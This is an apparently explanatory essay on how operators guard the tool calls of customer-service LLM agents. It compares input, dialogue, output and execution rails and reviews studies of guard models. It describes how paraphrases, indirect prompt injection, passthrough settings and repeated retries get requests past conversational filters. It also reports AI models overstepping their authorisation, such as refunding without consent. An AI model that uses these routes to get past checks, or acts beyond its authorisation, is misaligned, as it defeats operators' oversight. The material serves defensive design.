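# Paraphrase and indirect routes around conversational filters on LLM tool use

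## Tool calls, restricted actions and the places where a check can stand

A language model on its own produces only text, so companies connect it to software that can look up a customer's record, send an email or move money. Engineers call each of these programs a tool, and the model together with its tools an agent. An agent's operator usually has a list of restricted actions, which are effects on the outside world that the operator's policy forbids or allows only under certain conditions. For example, a bank might let its assistant read balances but not close accounts, and a shop might let its assistant refund purchases only to certain people.

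Many operators enforce the list of restricted actions by filtering the conversation. A filter might block a customer's message that asks for one of these actions, or a reply that promises one. But a paraphrase asks for the same action in other words, and a filter that catches one wording can miss another. An indirect route reaches the same effect through other tools, several steps or another channel. A model can also write a polite refusal and make the forbidden call anyway. The main alternative is to check the action when the model proposes it, though how much that helps depends heavily on the rule.

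### A shop with three rules

Take a shop whose customer service runs on an agent with three tools. One looks up orders, one issues refunds and one issues gift cards. The shop has these rules:

- Rule 1: refunds go only to the original payment method.
- Rule 2: at most $100 may be paid out per order.
- Rule 3: the customer must have agreed to the refund terms in the conversation.

Rule 2 covers money that leaves the shop by any tool, so a gift card counts towards the $100 just as a refund does.

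The invented shop closely resembles the simulated retailer in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. The retailer's written policy requires the agent to list the details of any cancellation, modification, return or exchange and get an explicit yes before going ahead. For returns, it allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, which is looser than Rule 1. The code of the tools enforces parts of the policy. For example, a call that names a payment method missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Other parts exist only as text in the model's instructions. In the benchmark's airline version, the cancellation tool does not check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, and the policy requires the agent to check this itself.

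### One turn of the loop

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a lamp arrived broken. The message goes first to the harness, the program that passes messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, the shop's instructions and a description of each tool.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes tool calling in five steps. The application sends the model a request along with the tools it may use. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the matching code. It then sends the model a second request that includes the result, and the model answers with text or more calls. For the lamp, the model might first call a tool to look up the order, then call another to refund it, and finally tell the customer that the money is on its way.

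A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For the lamp refund, the function might be `issue_refund`, with order 5120, amount 60 and the card on file as the destination. The model cannot run this function itself, so no money moves until the harness acts on the request. A response can contain zero, one or several calls, so a check that inspects only the first would miss the rest.

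*StepGuard* (2026), which trains models to judge agents' actions step by step, uses *u* for the user's request, *a*ₜ for the action the agent proposes at step *t*, and *o*ₜ for the resulting observation. The history *H*ₜ is the list of earlier pairs, from (*a*₁, *o*₁) to (*a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁). A check that runs before execution can use the request, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed action *a*ₜ. A filter on the customer's message can use only the wording of *u*, because the agent has not yet proposed an action. A reviewer who works from the finished record can use all of this information, but cannot stop a refund that has already gone out.

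### Walking along the loop

The earliest point to check is the user's message, before the LLM receives it. This check is often a text classifier, a model that labels a message or reply as allowed or forbidden.

The next place for a check is the dialogue flow, where an operator can install a dialogue rail, a rule that fires when a message is classified as an instance of a listed intent. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for such rules, first reduces the message to a canonical form, a short standard label such as "ask for refund". According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, the dialogue rails run after the message has been given that label.

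The third place for a check is the model's reply. In a plain chatbot, a check there covers everything the system can do. An agent also makes tool calls, so a check on its reply applies to the text the customer sees but not to the refund call.

An action-level check tests the proposed call. It uses the function's name and arguments, and it can also look up state, meaning records such as orders, permissions and earlier calls. Code (a deterministic check), a language model (a model judge) or a person can decide whether to allow the call. OpenAI recommends human approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands.

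A check can also examine the tool's result after the tool has run. This is too late to stop the refund, but it still matters for the next round, because the result becomes part of the model's input.

The last place for a check is the service that carries out the action, here the shop's payment system. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* describes a design with three parts: the model, an engine that extracts calls from the model's output, and an internal interface in front of each resource. The interface has to verify that the logged-in user may make this request with these parameters, and only the interface holds the passwords and keys. NVIDIA advises treating the model as "a web browser under the complete control of the user". On that view, the payment system should check a refund request from the assistant as strictly as one that came directly from the internet.

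Vendors name these places differently. The table compares the rail types in NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the four points where Microsoft lets operators attach controls to agents on its Foundry service, and OpenAI's options.

| Place in the loop | NVIDIA | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | input rail | user input | input guardrail |
| Dialogue flow | dialog rail | – | – |
| Model's reply | output rail | output | output guardrail |
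| Proposed call | execution rail | tool call (preview) | tool guardrail, human approval |
| Tool's result | execution rail | tool response (preview) | tool guardrail |

NVIDIA also has retrieval rails, which filter documents before the model reads them. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification makes a finer division, with eight interception points from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. At each point, a policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate.

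Developers tend to place checks on the conversation rather than on tool calls. NVIDIA describes input and output rails as the most common types, and Microsoft still labels both of its positions for tool checks as previews.

A check on the call does not have to check the shop's rules. In Microsoft's description, classification models trained to detect harmful content flag the risks at these points, but a $60 refund to the wrong card contains no harmful content. Where a check stands and how it decides are separate choices, so an operator can put a check in the right place and still have it look for the wrong thing. Placement has its own limit, since a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026, *guardscope*).

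### Missed violations and false blocks

A check can fail by letting through a forbidden request or call, which is a missed violation, or by stopping an allowed one, which is a false block. Operators care about both, because a shop that refused every refund would break none of its three rules but would lose customers.

NVIDIA acknowledges both failures in its own toolkit. The step that reduces messages to canonical forms sometimes generalises wrongly, so rails miss certain examples or fire unexpectedly. Some rails also block safe requests, and this happens more often when an operator runs several together, because each rail adds its own errors. If three checks each wrongly stop 2% of allowed requests, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 5.9%.

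Any error rate also depends on whether it counts requests or calls. Suppose a customer asks for a refund to a friend's card, and the assistant explains the rule and refunds the original card. The conversation contains a forbidden request but no forbidden call. *StepGuard* draws this distinction, noting that a context can contain a source of risk and remain safe if the agent handles it correctly. A filter that ended the conversation at the customer's first message would have caught the forbidden request but also prevented a refund the customer was entitled to. Conversely, a forbidden request that passes a message filter counts as a missed violation for that filter, even if a later check stops the resulting call and the shop loses nothing.

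### Where forbidden calls come from

The most obvious source of a restricted action is a user's request, which may be made in good faith. A customer whose old card has expired may reasonably want the money on the new one, but Rule 1 still forbids it.

A forbidden call can also start from instructions that someone has hidden in content the model reads, an attack known as prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, a 2023 guide, distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker talks to the model, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants text in an outside source that the application later feeds to the model. The direct form can be grouped with a user's own request for a forbidden call, since both arrive in the user's message. The indirect form is harder for a filter on that message to catch. In the shop, the planted text might sit in a product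 review or an order's notes field and reach the model when an honest customer's request triggers a lookup. The guide concludes that developers should treat any model output as potentially untrustworthy and keep authorisation outside the model.

A model can also overstep while pursuing a permitted task, even when nobody has asked for anything forbidden or planted an instruction. For example, when a customer complains about a late parcel, the assistant might issue a gift card that takes the order past its limit, or refund the purchase before the customer has accepted the terms. OpenAI scrapped the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly over this kind of behaviour. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in The Irish Times, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short on "staying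 within scope and authorisation".

*MAS-Guard* (2026), a set of guardrails for single agents and groups of agents, uses three separate model-based detectors. One looks for injected instructions in the user's turns, another looks for them in tool results, and the third judges whether the user's intent and the context support an action that changes something. This division can miss cases like that of the customer with the expired card. The request contains no injection and the user intends the refund, so none of the detectors, as described, would have clear grounds to flag it, even though the shop's rule forbids it.

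The forbidden refund always reaches the harness as a function name with arguments, whatever its origin. The best argument for checking there is that the check does not have to work out who prompted the refund or how they phrased the request.

### The conversation or the call

Which of the shop's rules, then, can an operator enforce by reading the conversation, and which by reading the call?

A tool call can be correctly formatted and still be forbidden. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls reliably fit the format the developer has declared, but a $5,000 refund to a stranger's card also fits that format. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that tests proposed actions against formal policies, starts from the same distinction between format and permission. Whether an action is permissible may depend on the backend's records, earlier actions, what the user has seen, a prior authorisation, or whether someone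 has already attempted the operation. The shop's three rules depend on different items from this list.

Rule 1 is well suited to a check on the tool call, because the refund call contains a destination, the order record contains the original payment method, and code can compare the two. A filter on the conversation would have to infer the destination from the customer's words, which may never mention it, since the model fills it in. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model supply arguments that the application already has. If the refund tool takes no destination and the shop's own code looks up the original card, the model can't break Rule 1 through that tool.

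Checking Rule 2 requires more information than the call contains. A $60 refund is within the limit by itself but over it if the same order has already produced a $50 payout. The $110 total appears in neither the customer's message nor the call, and it may not appear anywhere in the conversation if the earlier payout happened last week in another chat. The total is in the shop's records, so a check on the call can enforce Rule 2 only if it can consult those records and they cover gift cards as well as refunds.

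Rule 3 requires the customer's agreement, but a refund call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed. The scoring program in Yao and colleagues' benchmark has a similar limitation. It compares the final database with the correct one and looks for required information in the agent's replies. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which violates the policy, and still get full marks because the database ends up identical. A check that reads only calls and order records would miss the same violation. Enforcing Rule 3 requires establishing from the conversation that the customer agreed, and customers can phrase agreement in as many ways as they can phrase a request.

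## How a dialogue rail matches a request to a rule

A dialogue rail applies its rules to a message's canonical form instead of its wording, so it can match requests phrased in different ways. NeMo Guardrails is convenient for studying this process in detail because it is open source and NVIDIA publishes the prompts the toolkit sends to the language model.

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages in handling a message. The toolkit generates a canonical form for the message, then decides on the next step and carries it out, and finally writes the reply. Any stage can involve a call to the language model. After each action or reply, the toolkit looks for another step and stops when there is none, so one customer message can trigger several actions in a row.

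### The refund rule as a flow

Operators write dialogue rails in Colang, NVIDIA's language for describing conversations. According to NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, the language has two main building blocks. A message has a canonical form and usually a few example wordings, and a flow is a sequence of messages and actions. Rule 1 of the shop, that refunds go only to the original payment method, might look like this in the first version of Colang, next to a flow for ordinary refunds:

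```
define user ask for refund
  "I want my money back"
  "Please refund my order"

define user ask for refund to another card
  "Please refund my other card"
  "Send the money to a different card"

define bot explain card rule
  "We can only refund the card you paid with."

define flow ordinary refund
  user ask for refund
  execute issue_refund
  bot confirm refund

define flow refund to another card
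  user ask for refund to another card
  bot explain card rule
```

If a message gets the label `ask for refund to another card`, the last flow runs and the customer receives the fixed sentence about the card rule. If it gets the label `ask for refund`, the toolkit runs the refund function and then prompts the language model to write a confirmation, because the operator has not supplied one.

Neither flow contains a card number or an order. Rule 1 restricts where the money goes, but the rail checks only what the customer seems to be asking for. If the toolkit labels a request for a refund to another card `ask for refund`, the ordinary flow starts and the refund runs. An operator could make that flow compare the card with the order record, since a Colang flow can branch on the result of a function, but the comparison would run only in conversations that reach this flow.

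### From a customer's words to a label

Customers don't have to use one of the example wordings. The toolkit converts each example, and each new message, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a small model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The default model in NVIDIA's *Embedding Search Providers* is all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A common measure of how close two embeddings *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

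cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common.

This toy calculation uses invented numbers and embeddings with three entries, though real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose the example "Please refund my other card" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5, and the rail fires at a similarity of 0.75 or more.

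| Invented message | Invented embedding | Similarity to the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can the money go to my new card instead?" | (4, 3, 0) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 | match |
| "My wife paid half, so send her $30" | (2, 1, 2) | 10 / (5 × 3) = 0.67 | no match |
| "Has the refund reached my other card yet?" | (2, 6, 3) | 30 / (5 × 7) = 0.86 | match |

The first two messages are both requests for something Rule 1 forbids, but the rail catches only the first. The third comes from a customer who paid with the card in question and wants to know where the money is. The rail would apply the card rule to this message, which is a false block.

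No threshold gets all three messages right, because the third, which is allowed, is closer to the example than the second, which is forbidden. At 0.6 the rail catches the second message but still wrongly matches the third, while at 0.9 it lets the third through but misses the second. Adding an example about sending money to a relative could give the second message a closer match, but only if the operator thinks of it in advance.

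NeMo Guardrails can work almost exactly like this, in a mode that chooses the label using only embeddings. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* set the threshold at 0.75 and pass any request that scores below it to the language model. NVIDIA recommends the mode only when the operator has supplied enough examples, and suggests a threshold of 0.8 if the rail fires too often. The mode is off by default in the current list of settings, the *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*.

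By default, the toolkit uses similarity only to choose examples for the language model's prompt. It finds the five example wordings closest to the new message and adds them to the prompt with their labels. The prompt also contains general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation. The model then writes a label for the customer's last message. The default search has no minimum similarity, so the nearest examples go into the prompt even if none of them is close. A capable model may well therefore still recognise the message about the wife's $30 as a request to refund another card. It may also write a label that the operator never defined, such as `ask to split refund`.

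NVIDIA deliberately let the model generate labels that the operator hadn't defined. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit, contrasts canonical forms with the intents of older chatbots. A designer fixes the list of intents in advance and a classifier picks one, whereas a language model generates canonical forms freely, using the operator's labels as a guide. The prompt in NVIDIA's current tutorial does include an instruction to choose from a list, which in that example contains only one label, for greetings, but the model still labels a question about the capital of France `ask general question`.

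### When no flow matches

Suppose the request about the wife's $30 gets the label `ask to split refund`. None of the shop's flows starts with that label, so the toolkit searches the configuration for the most relevant flows, puts up to five of them into a prompt, and has the language model predict the next step. The model decides only when none of the operator's own flows supplies a next step.

Rebedea and colleagues present this ability to generalise as an advantage. If a travel company has written a flow for booking bus tickets and a customer wants a flight, the model should be able to produce a similar flow for flights. This is useful because no operator can write a flow for every request. But generalising can go wrong when an action is restricted. The shop has two flows the model could imitate, one that explains the card rule and one that calls `issue_refund`, so whether the bot issues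 a refund may depend on which flow looks more relevant.

NVIDIA's documentation indicates that an action can run this way without any of the operator's rules having fired. According to the NVIDIA architecture guide, the next step can be a message or an action, whether a flow or the model chose it. In "single call" mode, one call to the model covers all three stages and can predict only messages as next steps. NVIDIA therefore warns operators that this mode will not work if they want the model to decide on an action for a label it has generated itself, which suggests that the default mode allows this.

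NVIDIA gives no figures for how often a model would choose a restricted action. In its worked example of this path, the question about France, the model chooses to reply. An execution rail could still stop the refund.

In Colang 2.0, the operator has to switch this behaviour on. In NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails*, a flow that expects "hi" or "hello" responds only to those exact words until the operator activates a component called `llm continuation`. After that, the flow also recognises similar greetings, and the language model handles whatever remains unmatched. NVIDIA's *LLM Flows* shows that with labelling on but continuation off, a user's unexpected question gets no answer. With continuation on, the model writes and starts a new flow for a request that no existing flow covers.

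The strict setting is safer for refunds, since an unrecognised wording triggers nothing, but it would leave many customers without an answer. The embeddings-only mode allows a compromise, because the operator can assign a fixed label to every message that scores below the threshold. The shop could call it `unclear request` and write a flow that hands the conversation to an employee. The message about the wife's $30 would then reach a person instead of depending on the model's guess, but so would every unusual, allowable request. The third message in the table would still get the wrong answer, because it scores above the threshold.

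### Passthrough mode and tool calls

In the flows above, the toolkit runs the refund function. For agents whose model returns tool calls for the application to run, NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* recommends a setting called passthrough mode. NVIDIA says the toolkit's internal tasks, such as writing a canonical form, do not need tools and may give wrong results if the model has tools available while doing them. Passthrough also lets the model handle tool calls and their results properly.

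It is unclear whether dialogue rails still run in passthrough mode. The tools guide doesn't mention them, and its sample configuration has one check on the user's message, one on the reply, and no Colang dialogue flow. The guide does show that an output rail works in this mode. In its example, a tool returns an offensive string, which appears in the final answer when only the input rail is on, because tool results do not go through input rails. The user gets a refusal when the output rail is on as well.

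NVIDIA's *Configuration Structure*, which covers the company's platform service, contradicts even this. It defines passthrough as a setting that bypasses all rails and forwards the request directly to the model. The two pages describe different products, which may explain the conflict, but neither gives an operator reason to rely on a dialogue rail in passthrough mode. An operator who has written the refund flow above should assume that it doesn't run in that mode until a test shows that it does.

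The two checks in the sample configuration would not replace the flow. The input check uses a model to judge whether the message contains harmful data, explicit content or personal information, or asks the bot to impersonate someone or forget its rules. The output check looks for explicit, abusive, harmful or offensive language. A polite request to refund another card would probably pass the input check, and a polite confirmation would pass the output check. The sample application then reads the tool calls from the model's response and runs them directly. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* also describes rails for the calls themselves, which check that the tool's name is allowed and the arguments fit the declared format.

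Settings other than passthrough can also keep a dialogue rail from running. An application can skip dialogue rails for a single request. According to NVIDIA's configuration guide, which was written for an earlier version, dialogue rails do not support models that return their reasoning along with the answer. NVIDIA's newer IORails engine, which operators have to switch on, raises an error at start-up if the configuration contains dialogue rails, but the standard engine still supports them.

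Operators have another reason to skip the three-stage process because, according to Rebedea and colleagues, it takes about three times as long and costs about three times as much as a plain reply. In an example from NVIDIA's *Generation Options*, answering a simple greeting takes five model calls and 3.54 seconds when input, dialogue and output rails are all on.

### The 2023 evaluation

To measure how often the toolkit chooses the right label and the right next step, Rebedea and colleagues turned two existing collections of labelled messages into Colang applications. One contains banking questions with 77 intents and the other small talk with 76. They tested at most three messages per intent, 231 for banking and 226 for small talk, and varied the number of example wordings stored for each intent.

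The banking results are more relevant for a shop because the intents are narrower and more similar to each other. An exact match requires the model to write the label word for word. A similarity match also accepts a label whose embedding is close enough to the correct label's, with a threshold of 0.6.

| Model | Stored examples per intent | Right label, exact match | Right label, similarity match | Right next step, exact match |
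|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | all | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65% | – | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50% | – | 63% |
| llama2-13b-chat | all | 76% | – | 78% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | all | 70% | 76% | 75% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | all | 38% | 73% | 45% |
| dolly-v2-3b | all | 32% | 62% | 40% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of stored examples. With one example per intent, text-davinci-003 labelled half of the banking messages correctly, compared with 77% with all the stored examples. On small talk, the same model's accuracy rose from 65% to 89%. Rebedea and colleagues conclude that a rail needs at least three examples per canonical form to work well, though with three the banking score was only 65%.

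gpt-3.5-turbo had a different problem. For about a third of the messages, it wrote a label that was close to the right one but not identical, so its score rises from 38% to 73% when near matches count. Reducing messages to labels is supposed to remove differences in wording, but here the labels themselves varied. A flow that requires the exact label would not have fired on those messages.

The model got the next step right more often than the label, presumably because it can still choose a sensible step after writing a label that does not appear in any flow.

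These percentages are not rates of missed violations, because a wrong label does no harm if it leads to the same step as the right one. On the other hand, every test message belonged to one of the known intents, and nobody had written the messages to get around a rule. With 231 messages, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way on a score of 82%. The models are several generations old, and a current one would very likely do better.

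The paper also reports a much higher figure for input and output moderation rails, which use a language model to judge whether a message or reply is harmful. On 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93% of the harmful ones without any rails. With both moderation rails, the system blocked close to 99% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the helpful ones. For text-davinci-003, adding the rails raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 24% to 97%, but also blocked 5% of the helpful ones. Because these rails check for harm, the results have little bearing on an ordinary refund request that breaks a shop's rule. Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit as a stand-alone solution where possible, especially for safety.

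Newer figures for the labelling step are hard to find. On its developer product page, NVIDIA advertises a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in policy compliance, with half a second of added delay, when five guardrails run together. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of dialogue rails.

### A guard that stopped every attack

A more recent test, on an agent that calls an outside service, gave a perfect score. In *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that finds satellite images and writes the calls to the image catalogue, and they put a guard made with NeMo Guardrails in front of it. A second language model acted as the attacker in five-turn conversations, adjusting its approach as it went, and a third model scored each response from 0 (the attack failed completely) to 1.

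The attacker had three objectives: to make the assistant produce malformed, excessive or manipulated calls, to draw it into an inappropriate tone or topic, and to lead it off its task. With the guard in place, every attack scored 0. The guard intercepted the attacker's messages and answered them itself, so none reached the assistant.

For comparison, Gao and colleagues ran the assistant with safety instructions in its prompt and no guard. Attacks on its tool calls scored 0.091 on average, with a median of 0, but a few scored 1. Most attempts would have failed anyway, so the guard helped by stopping the rare ones that would have succeeded. That still matters a lot if one bad call can do serious damage.

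The test was small, however, and Gao and colleagues do not say how many attacks the guard faced. Their usual set-up used four attacker personas for each of the three objectives and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 60 conversations. If the guard faced one such round and the conversations were independent, the true success rate of the attacks could be as high as about 5% even though none succeeded. For the 20 conversations aimed at the assistant's calls, it could be as high as about 14%.

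The bigger gap is that the study gives no rate for false blocks. A guard that refused every message would also have scored 0 on every attack. Gao and colleagues found their guard "overly rigid" in conversation and ran the rest of their experiments without it.

They also left the guard's design for a later paper. They describe the guard as in effect a deterministic policy executor. That description fits the part that runs Colang flows, but not a step in which a language model assigns the label. The guard combined checks on the user's message, dialogue flows and checks on the reply, and the published results do not show which stage stopped the attacks.

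## How text classifiers respond to rewording and to requests split over several turns

A text classifier learns from examples instead of using the labels and flows of a dialogue rail. Its developer collects messages marked as allowed or forbidden and trains a model to predict the marks. The model scores each new message, and the system blocks any message whose score reaches a threshold. In effect, the model has learned a boundary between allowed and blocked messages, and every message falls on one side of it, even one unlike anything in the training data.

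An operator who adds an example wording to a dialogue rail knows which label it supports. Adding a training example to a classifier is less predictable, because it can shift the classifier's boundary in places the operator never considered, and nobody can tell where the boundary is by inspecting the model. But a classifier trained on enough other ways of redirecting money might catch the message about the wife's $30 even if no training example resembles it.

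Many current classifiers are guard models, language models trained to judge whether text is safe. A guard model often answers with one word, and its score compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

*s* = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe))

Off-the-shelf guard models mostly screen for harmful content, so a shop that wanted a classifier for Rule 1 would have to train one on its own labelled messages. Published error rates show only how this kind of classifier behaves in general.

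### Where to put the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces missed violations but adds false blocks, and raising it does the opposite, as with the similarity threshold of a dialogue rail. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off for phishing detection, with Claude Sonnet 4 scoring the emails. Its method sets the threshold to limit how often legitimate emails trigger action. This cut false blocks from 4% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%, so the number missed doubled.

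Suppose the shop had a classifier with these error rates and received 10,000 messages, of which 1% were forbidden.

| Setting | False blocks among 9,900 allowed messages | Missed violations among 100 forbidden messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 396 | about 6 |
| After the change | 79 | about 12 |

Before the change, about four in five blocked messages would be messages the shop should have allowed, because allowed messages are so much more common than forbidden ones. The stricter limit on false blocks spares 317 customers from being wrongly blocked and lets through about six more forbidden requests. The change is worthwhile unless a missed violation harms the shop more than about 50 times as much as a false block.

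Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, writes this comparison as a formula:

*R* = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are forbidden, FA the rate of false blocks, Miss the rate of missed violations, and λ the weight given to a missed violation relative to a false block. Hu tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. On average, the four dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses, and changing the threshold will not fix a classifier whose training left out the operator's rule.

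Some guards produce scores that leave little room to adjust the blocking threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that reasons before giving its verdict and finds that 99.8% of its scores are 0 or 1. When limited to a 1% rate of false blocks, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

### Same meaning, different verdict

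Rewording a text changes its score, and the verdict flips if the new score crosses the threshold. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often this happens in six open guard models. They had a small language model reword texts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hostility towards social groups, and then discard any rewordings it judged to have changed the meaning.

The guards scored each text from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5. The flip rate is the share of original texts for which at least one rewording got the opposite verdict.

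| Guard model | Original clearly unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Original in between | Original clearly safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips are unsurprising in the middle column, where scores start near the threshold. The first column is more worrying, because the guards rejected the original texts by a wide margin but accepted at least one rewording of many of them. Rewording almost never caused the guards to block a clearly safe text.

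The first column probably overstates the problem, though. A single flip in a set of rewordings is enough to count, so larger sets give higher rates. The percentages also seem to be based on small counts. For example, the unrounded figure for the smaller Granite model, 35.71%, matches 5 out of 14. Some of the flips may also be correct responses to a changed meaning, because the model that checked the rewordings was not very reliable. Against human ratings of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough by the standard Pinneri and Louizos adopted, although accepting only its most confident answers raised this to about 92%.

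Unreliable filtering can't explain all of the variation in the guards' scores. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked sets of 15 to 18 refusals and agreements by hand, and scores still varied within a set. In one example, two ways of declining to answer scored 0.98 and 0.41. But all of these texts represent a model's replies, so the results apply only by analogy to filters on customers' requests.

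Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all rewordings of a text alike. For a set of *n* rewordings with scores *p*ᵢ, training minimises the average distance from a common target *p̂*:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|

The choice of target affects the guard's accuracy as well as its consistency. If five wordings of a text scored 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, the mean would be 0.52, and training towards it would teach the guard to accept a text that it rejects in three of the five wordings. The method instead checks whether a few unusually high or low scores are skewing the set. In this example the two high scores are skewing it upwards, so the method chooses the 25th percentile, 0.25. In the experiments, training towards the mean often produced the fewest flips but made the guards less accurate. Few flips do not show that a guard is accurate, because a guard that labels everything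 safe never changes its verdict.

With the method's own target, the flip rate averaged over the three columns fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma. Accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose for five of the six models and barely changed for the sixth. On styles absent from the guards' training data, such as legalese, clearly unsafe texts flipped less often in all six models, but clearly safe texts flipped more often in three of them, which means more false blocks.

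In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) used a program to reword tool calls without changing their meaning. The program took calls that agents had proposed in two safety test sets and rewrote each one as Python code or a shell command. It then converted each version back to check that the tool and its arguments were identical. Eleven guards judged the original and rewritten calls. To allow for random variation, Demirkiran and Ernstberger subtracted the changes in verdict caused by edits that should not matter, such as extra spaces.

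The shell version barely affected the strongest general-purpose models. On the AgentDojo test set, it changed none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed one more of the 352 unsafe calls. Four of the five guards built for agents did much worse, with false-block rates rising by 21 to 47 percentage points. One of them, TS-Guard, went from blocking 7.8% of harmless calls to blocking 29%. It also caught slightly more unsafe calls, but became worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones. The fifth guard, StepGuard, hardly changed, and with so few guards Demirkiran and Ernstberger could not determine why it differed from the others.

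A 40-line program that converted the code back into a standard tool call before the guard saw it removed the effect entirely. The program does for calls what a canonical form is meant to do for messages, but without approximation. It can't do this for ordinary prose, because prose has no fixed rules for converting it back, but prose was also the mildest change in the study. When a sentence replaced the formal call, the seven guards that accept free text changed at most about 3% more verdicts than they did for extra spaces.

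Benchmark scores may overstate how well a classifier handles new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public test prompts and 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The new prompts differed in content as well as wording, so rewording may account for only part of the drop.

### What repeated tries do to a small miss rate

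A customer whose message the shop blocks can try again. If every try has the same chance *p* of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out for attacks on models. For a classifier that misses 2% of forbidden requests, 50 tries give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Real tries are not independent. If the classifier always gives the same text the same score, sending a blocked message 50 times achieves nothing. Requests also differ in how hard they are to catch, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1. If every try uses a new random request, the simple formula still holds with the average rate. A series of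 tries at one request succeeds less often, because many requests have almost no chance however often someone tries them.

The last column below uses a Beta distribution with invented parameters (0.1 and 4.9), chosen to give an average of 2%.

| Tries | Independent tries | Repeated tries at one request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |

A person who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than either column shows, because their chance of success may rise with each try. The 64% figure is therefore not a forecast or an upper limit.

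*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation that estimating a single-try rate and putting it into the formula gives a biased answer. The better method for testing classifiers is to try each request *n* times, with *n* much larger than the number of tries *k* that matters, and count the successes *c*. The estimate for that request is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the chance that *k* tries picked at random from the *n* include at least one success.

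A limit on retries helps a great deal against one persistent person. If the shop passes the conversation to an employee after three blocked messages, the 64% chance falls to about 6%. But the limit has to apply to something hard to replace, because someone with 20 accounts gets 60 tries and, under the same assumptions, a 70% chance. A limit also doesn't help when many people each try once. If 1,000 customers each make one forbidden request, about 20 of the requests will get past the classifier.

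Honest customers also reword and retry blocked requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 4% of allowed requests and each try is independent, fewer than one in 15,000 customers would have three wordings of an allowed request blocked in a row. The actual share would be higher, because a request that is close to the classifier's boundary in one wording will often be close to it in the next.

### A request spread over several messages

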